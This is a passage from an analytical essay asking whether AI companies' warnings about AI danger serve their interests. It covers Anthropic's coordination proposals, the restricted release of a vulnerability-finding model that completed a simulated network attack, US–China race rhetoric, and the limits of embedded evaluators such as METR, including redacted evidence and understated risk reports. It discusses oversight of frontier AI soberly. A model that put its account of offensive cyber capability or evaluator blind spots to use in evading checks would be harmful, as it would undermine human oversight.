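He begins with experts who don't work for the big companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Others left well-paid jobs to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, a few days before Amodei's essay, and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives".

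This evidence makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the danger, but they may still gain from it. A drug company profits when independent doctors agree that a disease is serious, and it might overcharge for the cure.

The science writer Philip Ball objects instead that the industry has set the terms on which everybody discusses AI. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best. That applies to Alexander's survey too, because skill at building AI doesn't make someone an expert on how wars start or how power grids fail. Ball's argument is a reason to ask other kinds of experts as well, but it can't show that the researchers are wrong.

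Alexander's second reason is that the executives gave these warnings long before they had companies to promote. In 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a long written debate about the risks of superintelligence. This is strong evidence that he means what he says, and Karpf grants it too.

A chief executive's warning is weaker evidence that he is right than that he is sincere, because of who starts AI companies. Suppose only one researcher in ten thinks AI will soon be enormously powerful, and only those researchers found companies to build it. Every chief executive would then sincerely warn about its power, even though nine in ten researchers disagreed. The survey is useful because it suggests that serious worry is common among researchers generally.

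Alexander's last reason is that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb", because warnings frighten customers, invite regulation and give opposing lawyers something to quote. This is a persuasive argument against a secret plan, but a warning that hurts sales this year can still benefit the company if it lets the company help write the rules. People who deny the danger have a financial interest too. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

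Amodei's sincerity explains why he gives warnings. His company's interests are more likely to affect which remedies he prefers, perhaps without his noticing.

### Rules that suit the leader

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf focuses on Amodei's remedies, calling them "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". For instance, the government would require every company to do the kinds of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf adds that Amodei is evidently not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

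One sentence in Amodei's essay supports this case more than anything Karpf quotes. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company has to obey the same speed limit, a leader that is six months ahead stays about six months ahead, and its rivals lose the chance to overtake it with a sudden burst of progress. Agreements among rivals to hold back their products are generally suspect under competition law, which is one reason the second step would need the government's help.

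Some evidence points away from self-interest. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that spare smaller companies not working at the frontier. The idea of coordination also predates Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so Amodei could not have designed it to favour the company. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, a policy adviser Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017 suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

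Anthropic's rivals would have little reason to support a plan that helped only Anthropic. They may have agreed quickly because they share its concern about the danger, or because the plan would protect all four companies from newcomers. The details of a law would help show which explanation is right. A speed limit that the leading companies administered themselves would be a good way to keep out newcomers, but it would be a poor way if it applied only above a very high level of spending and a public agency could tighten it against the companies' wishes.

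### Selling protection from one's own product

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the closest case so far to the fourth accusation. Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. It judged the model too dangerous for general release and instead offered it to about a dozen large partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

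Anthropic promised these defenders up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Once the free use ran out, the defenders would pay about five times what Anthropic charged for its best public model.

The case is mixed by Tilly's test for a racketeer. The danger was real. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model the same month and found it was the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small company network. Anthropic did not create the flaws, some of which were decades old, but it did create a cheap way to find them and then offered it to the people who would suffer if someone else had it.

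The arrangement has one feature of a racket, but its initial terms were unlike a racket's. A racketeer wants the victim to stay vulnerable, whereas a repaired flaw stays repaired, and the free use kept the early price low. A more serious worry is that a private company decided who would get protection first, and mostly chose large American firms. A small foreign bank had no say in that decision and no way to appeal it.

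The head start lasted about two months. In June, according to The Decoder, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public. From then on, everyone outside the programme depended on that model's safeguards and on how quickly the defenders had worked.

That same month Amodei cited Mythos Preview as proof "beyond doubt" that AI had become a tool of strategic importance. The chief executive's best evidence for his warning was now his own company's product. This did not make the warning less accurate, but the danger is hard to describe as wholly external when the company selling the product can demonstrate it.

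### When rivals would build it anyway

AI companies usually answer that the danger would exist without them, because somebody else would build the same thing. This was partly true of Mythos Preview, since OpenAI was offering approved defenders its own cybersecurity model within weeks.

The argument that rivals would build dangerous AI anyway is weakest for the leading company, which Karpf believes is Anthropic. Suppose three companies would reach some dangerous ability after 12, 18 and 19 months. The danger would arrive six months later if the leader quit, but no later if the slowest did. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, so by his own reckoning six months matters a good deal.

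If all three quit, the danger might not arrive for years. Each can truthfully say that the others would go ahead without it, even though the three together cause the whole problem. A company that relies on this answer should therefore want a rule that binds everyone, including itself. Amodei does ask for one, which the answer alone would not lead anyone to expect.

The answer also assumes that a company doesn't change what its rivals do. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This effect appears to be large, because people who feared a careless AI developer have twice started another one. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and others left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, partly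 because they doubted that it took safety seriously enough.

Amodei replies that a careful company can make the others more careful, which he calls a race to the top. When candidates accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Some evidence supports his claim. According to Anthropic, its 2023 policy on scaling up AI safely was the first of its kind, and by early 2025 more than 16 companies had promised to follow safety plans. But governments had pressed for those promises at international summits, so imitation doesn't fully explain them.

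Whether Anthropic has made the world safer on balance depends on how much it sped up its rivals compared with how much it improved their behaviour, and nobody has a good measure of either.

### The race with China

Governments also gain from warnings, and the most useful one to the US government has been about China. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the claim that the two countries are racing to build an AI that would let the winner dominate the world. He found little evidence that China's government was in such a race, and warned that Americans who acted on the claim could make it come true.

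The warning that China could win the AI race has been useful to people with other aims. In March 2025, while fighting several copyright lawsuits, OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not rely on fair use of copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". The Trump administration called its AI plan that July *Winning the Race* and used it to argue for lighter regulation. Anthropic told governments after the Paris summit in February 2025 that democracies had to keep the lead, and it supports export controls that also hold back its Chinese competitors.

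American policy has not always matched the warnings about AI. In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful AI chips to China in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. Some officials argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, but the decision makes it hard to believe that the whole government saw AI as a decisive weapon on which national survival depended.

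The United States and China really are rivals in AI. In 2017 China's government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it aims to build AI with general human abilities, and in January 2025 it released a model that came close to the best American one of its type. Both countries' armed forces want the technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts only that China's leaders were staking everything on superintelligence. A state can compete hard for chips, customers and weapons without doing that. The distinction matters because ordinary competition leaves time for safety rules, which a race for world domination seems not to allow.

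Talks between the US and China in late 2026 weaken the bleakest version of the story. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it while asking Washington to keep its export controls. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also announced an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that it appeared in neither side's written statements.

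Governments give up little by setting up a hotline and nothing by making vague promises, so these steps are weak evidence that either side will hold back. They are better evidence that both sides fear accidents, which they can do without trusting each other. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a body wider than any one coalition should have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them. Such a body would at least have no national lead to protect, but it would need both governments to let its inspectors in.

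### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can't judge most of these warnings without seeing what the companies see, and Amodei's first step is meant to let them see it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not block METR's conclusions, but the company kept the right to remove confidential information from what METR published.

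METR's first large report from inside an AI company showed the value and the limits of this arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing some fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

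This supports the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, and METR did not set out to agree with him. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

Readers have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable motive but also a commercial one. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which had few significant redactions. The companies seem to become more secretive as the questions get closer to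 how they make progress.

Anthropic's August risk report is an awkward case for critics who think the company exaggerates AI's dangers, because Anthropic told the public less than it told an evaluator. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the speedup was plausibly higher.

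The difference may arise because a warning about the whole industry puts no special burden on the company that gives it, while an admission about its own research can trigger its own safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by July. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected of future models. The rounding may have been innocent, and Amodei had openly named the acceleration as his first concern in September. Still, people who check such warnings should look for understatement as well as exaggeration.

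METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a flawed staff survey that counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

Its critics doubt that this is enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is understaffed, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing from them. Karpf doubts that any such evaluator can stay independent for long. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. He also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work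 inside banks, because the law puts those supervisors there and backs them with heavy fines.

Karpf prefers a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. The comparison fits Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, better than it fits METR. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), says that pooled or government money would be better but that neither exists yet. It also admits that there are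 no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' claims about safety are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, a problem that better funding wouldn't solve. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and notice when an evaluator is too friendly. That would also help with Ball's complaint, since METR's staff and donors mostly take the danger seriously already and may be better at catching a company that plays it down than one that exaggerates it.

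Even evaluators with full access can't settle every warning. They can measure how fast models are improving, but Amodei's botnet warning is a forecast about systems that did not exist when he wrote it. Evaluators can record such forecasts and check them when the date arrives. The 6 to 12 months he gave will end in September 2027.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence that already exists. Legislators could then read what METR read without giving it to the company's competitors. Unlike METR, Congress can compel Anthropic to hand over evidence, though most legislators would need someone like METR to explain it.
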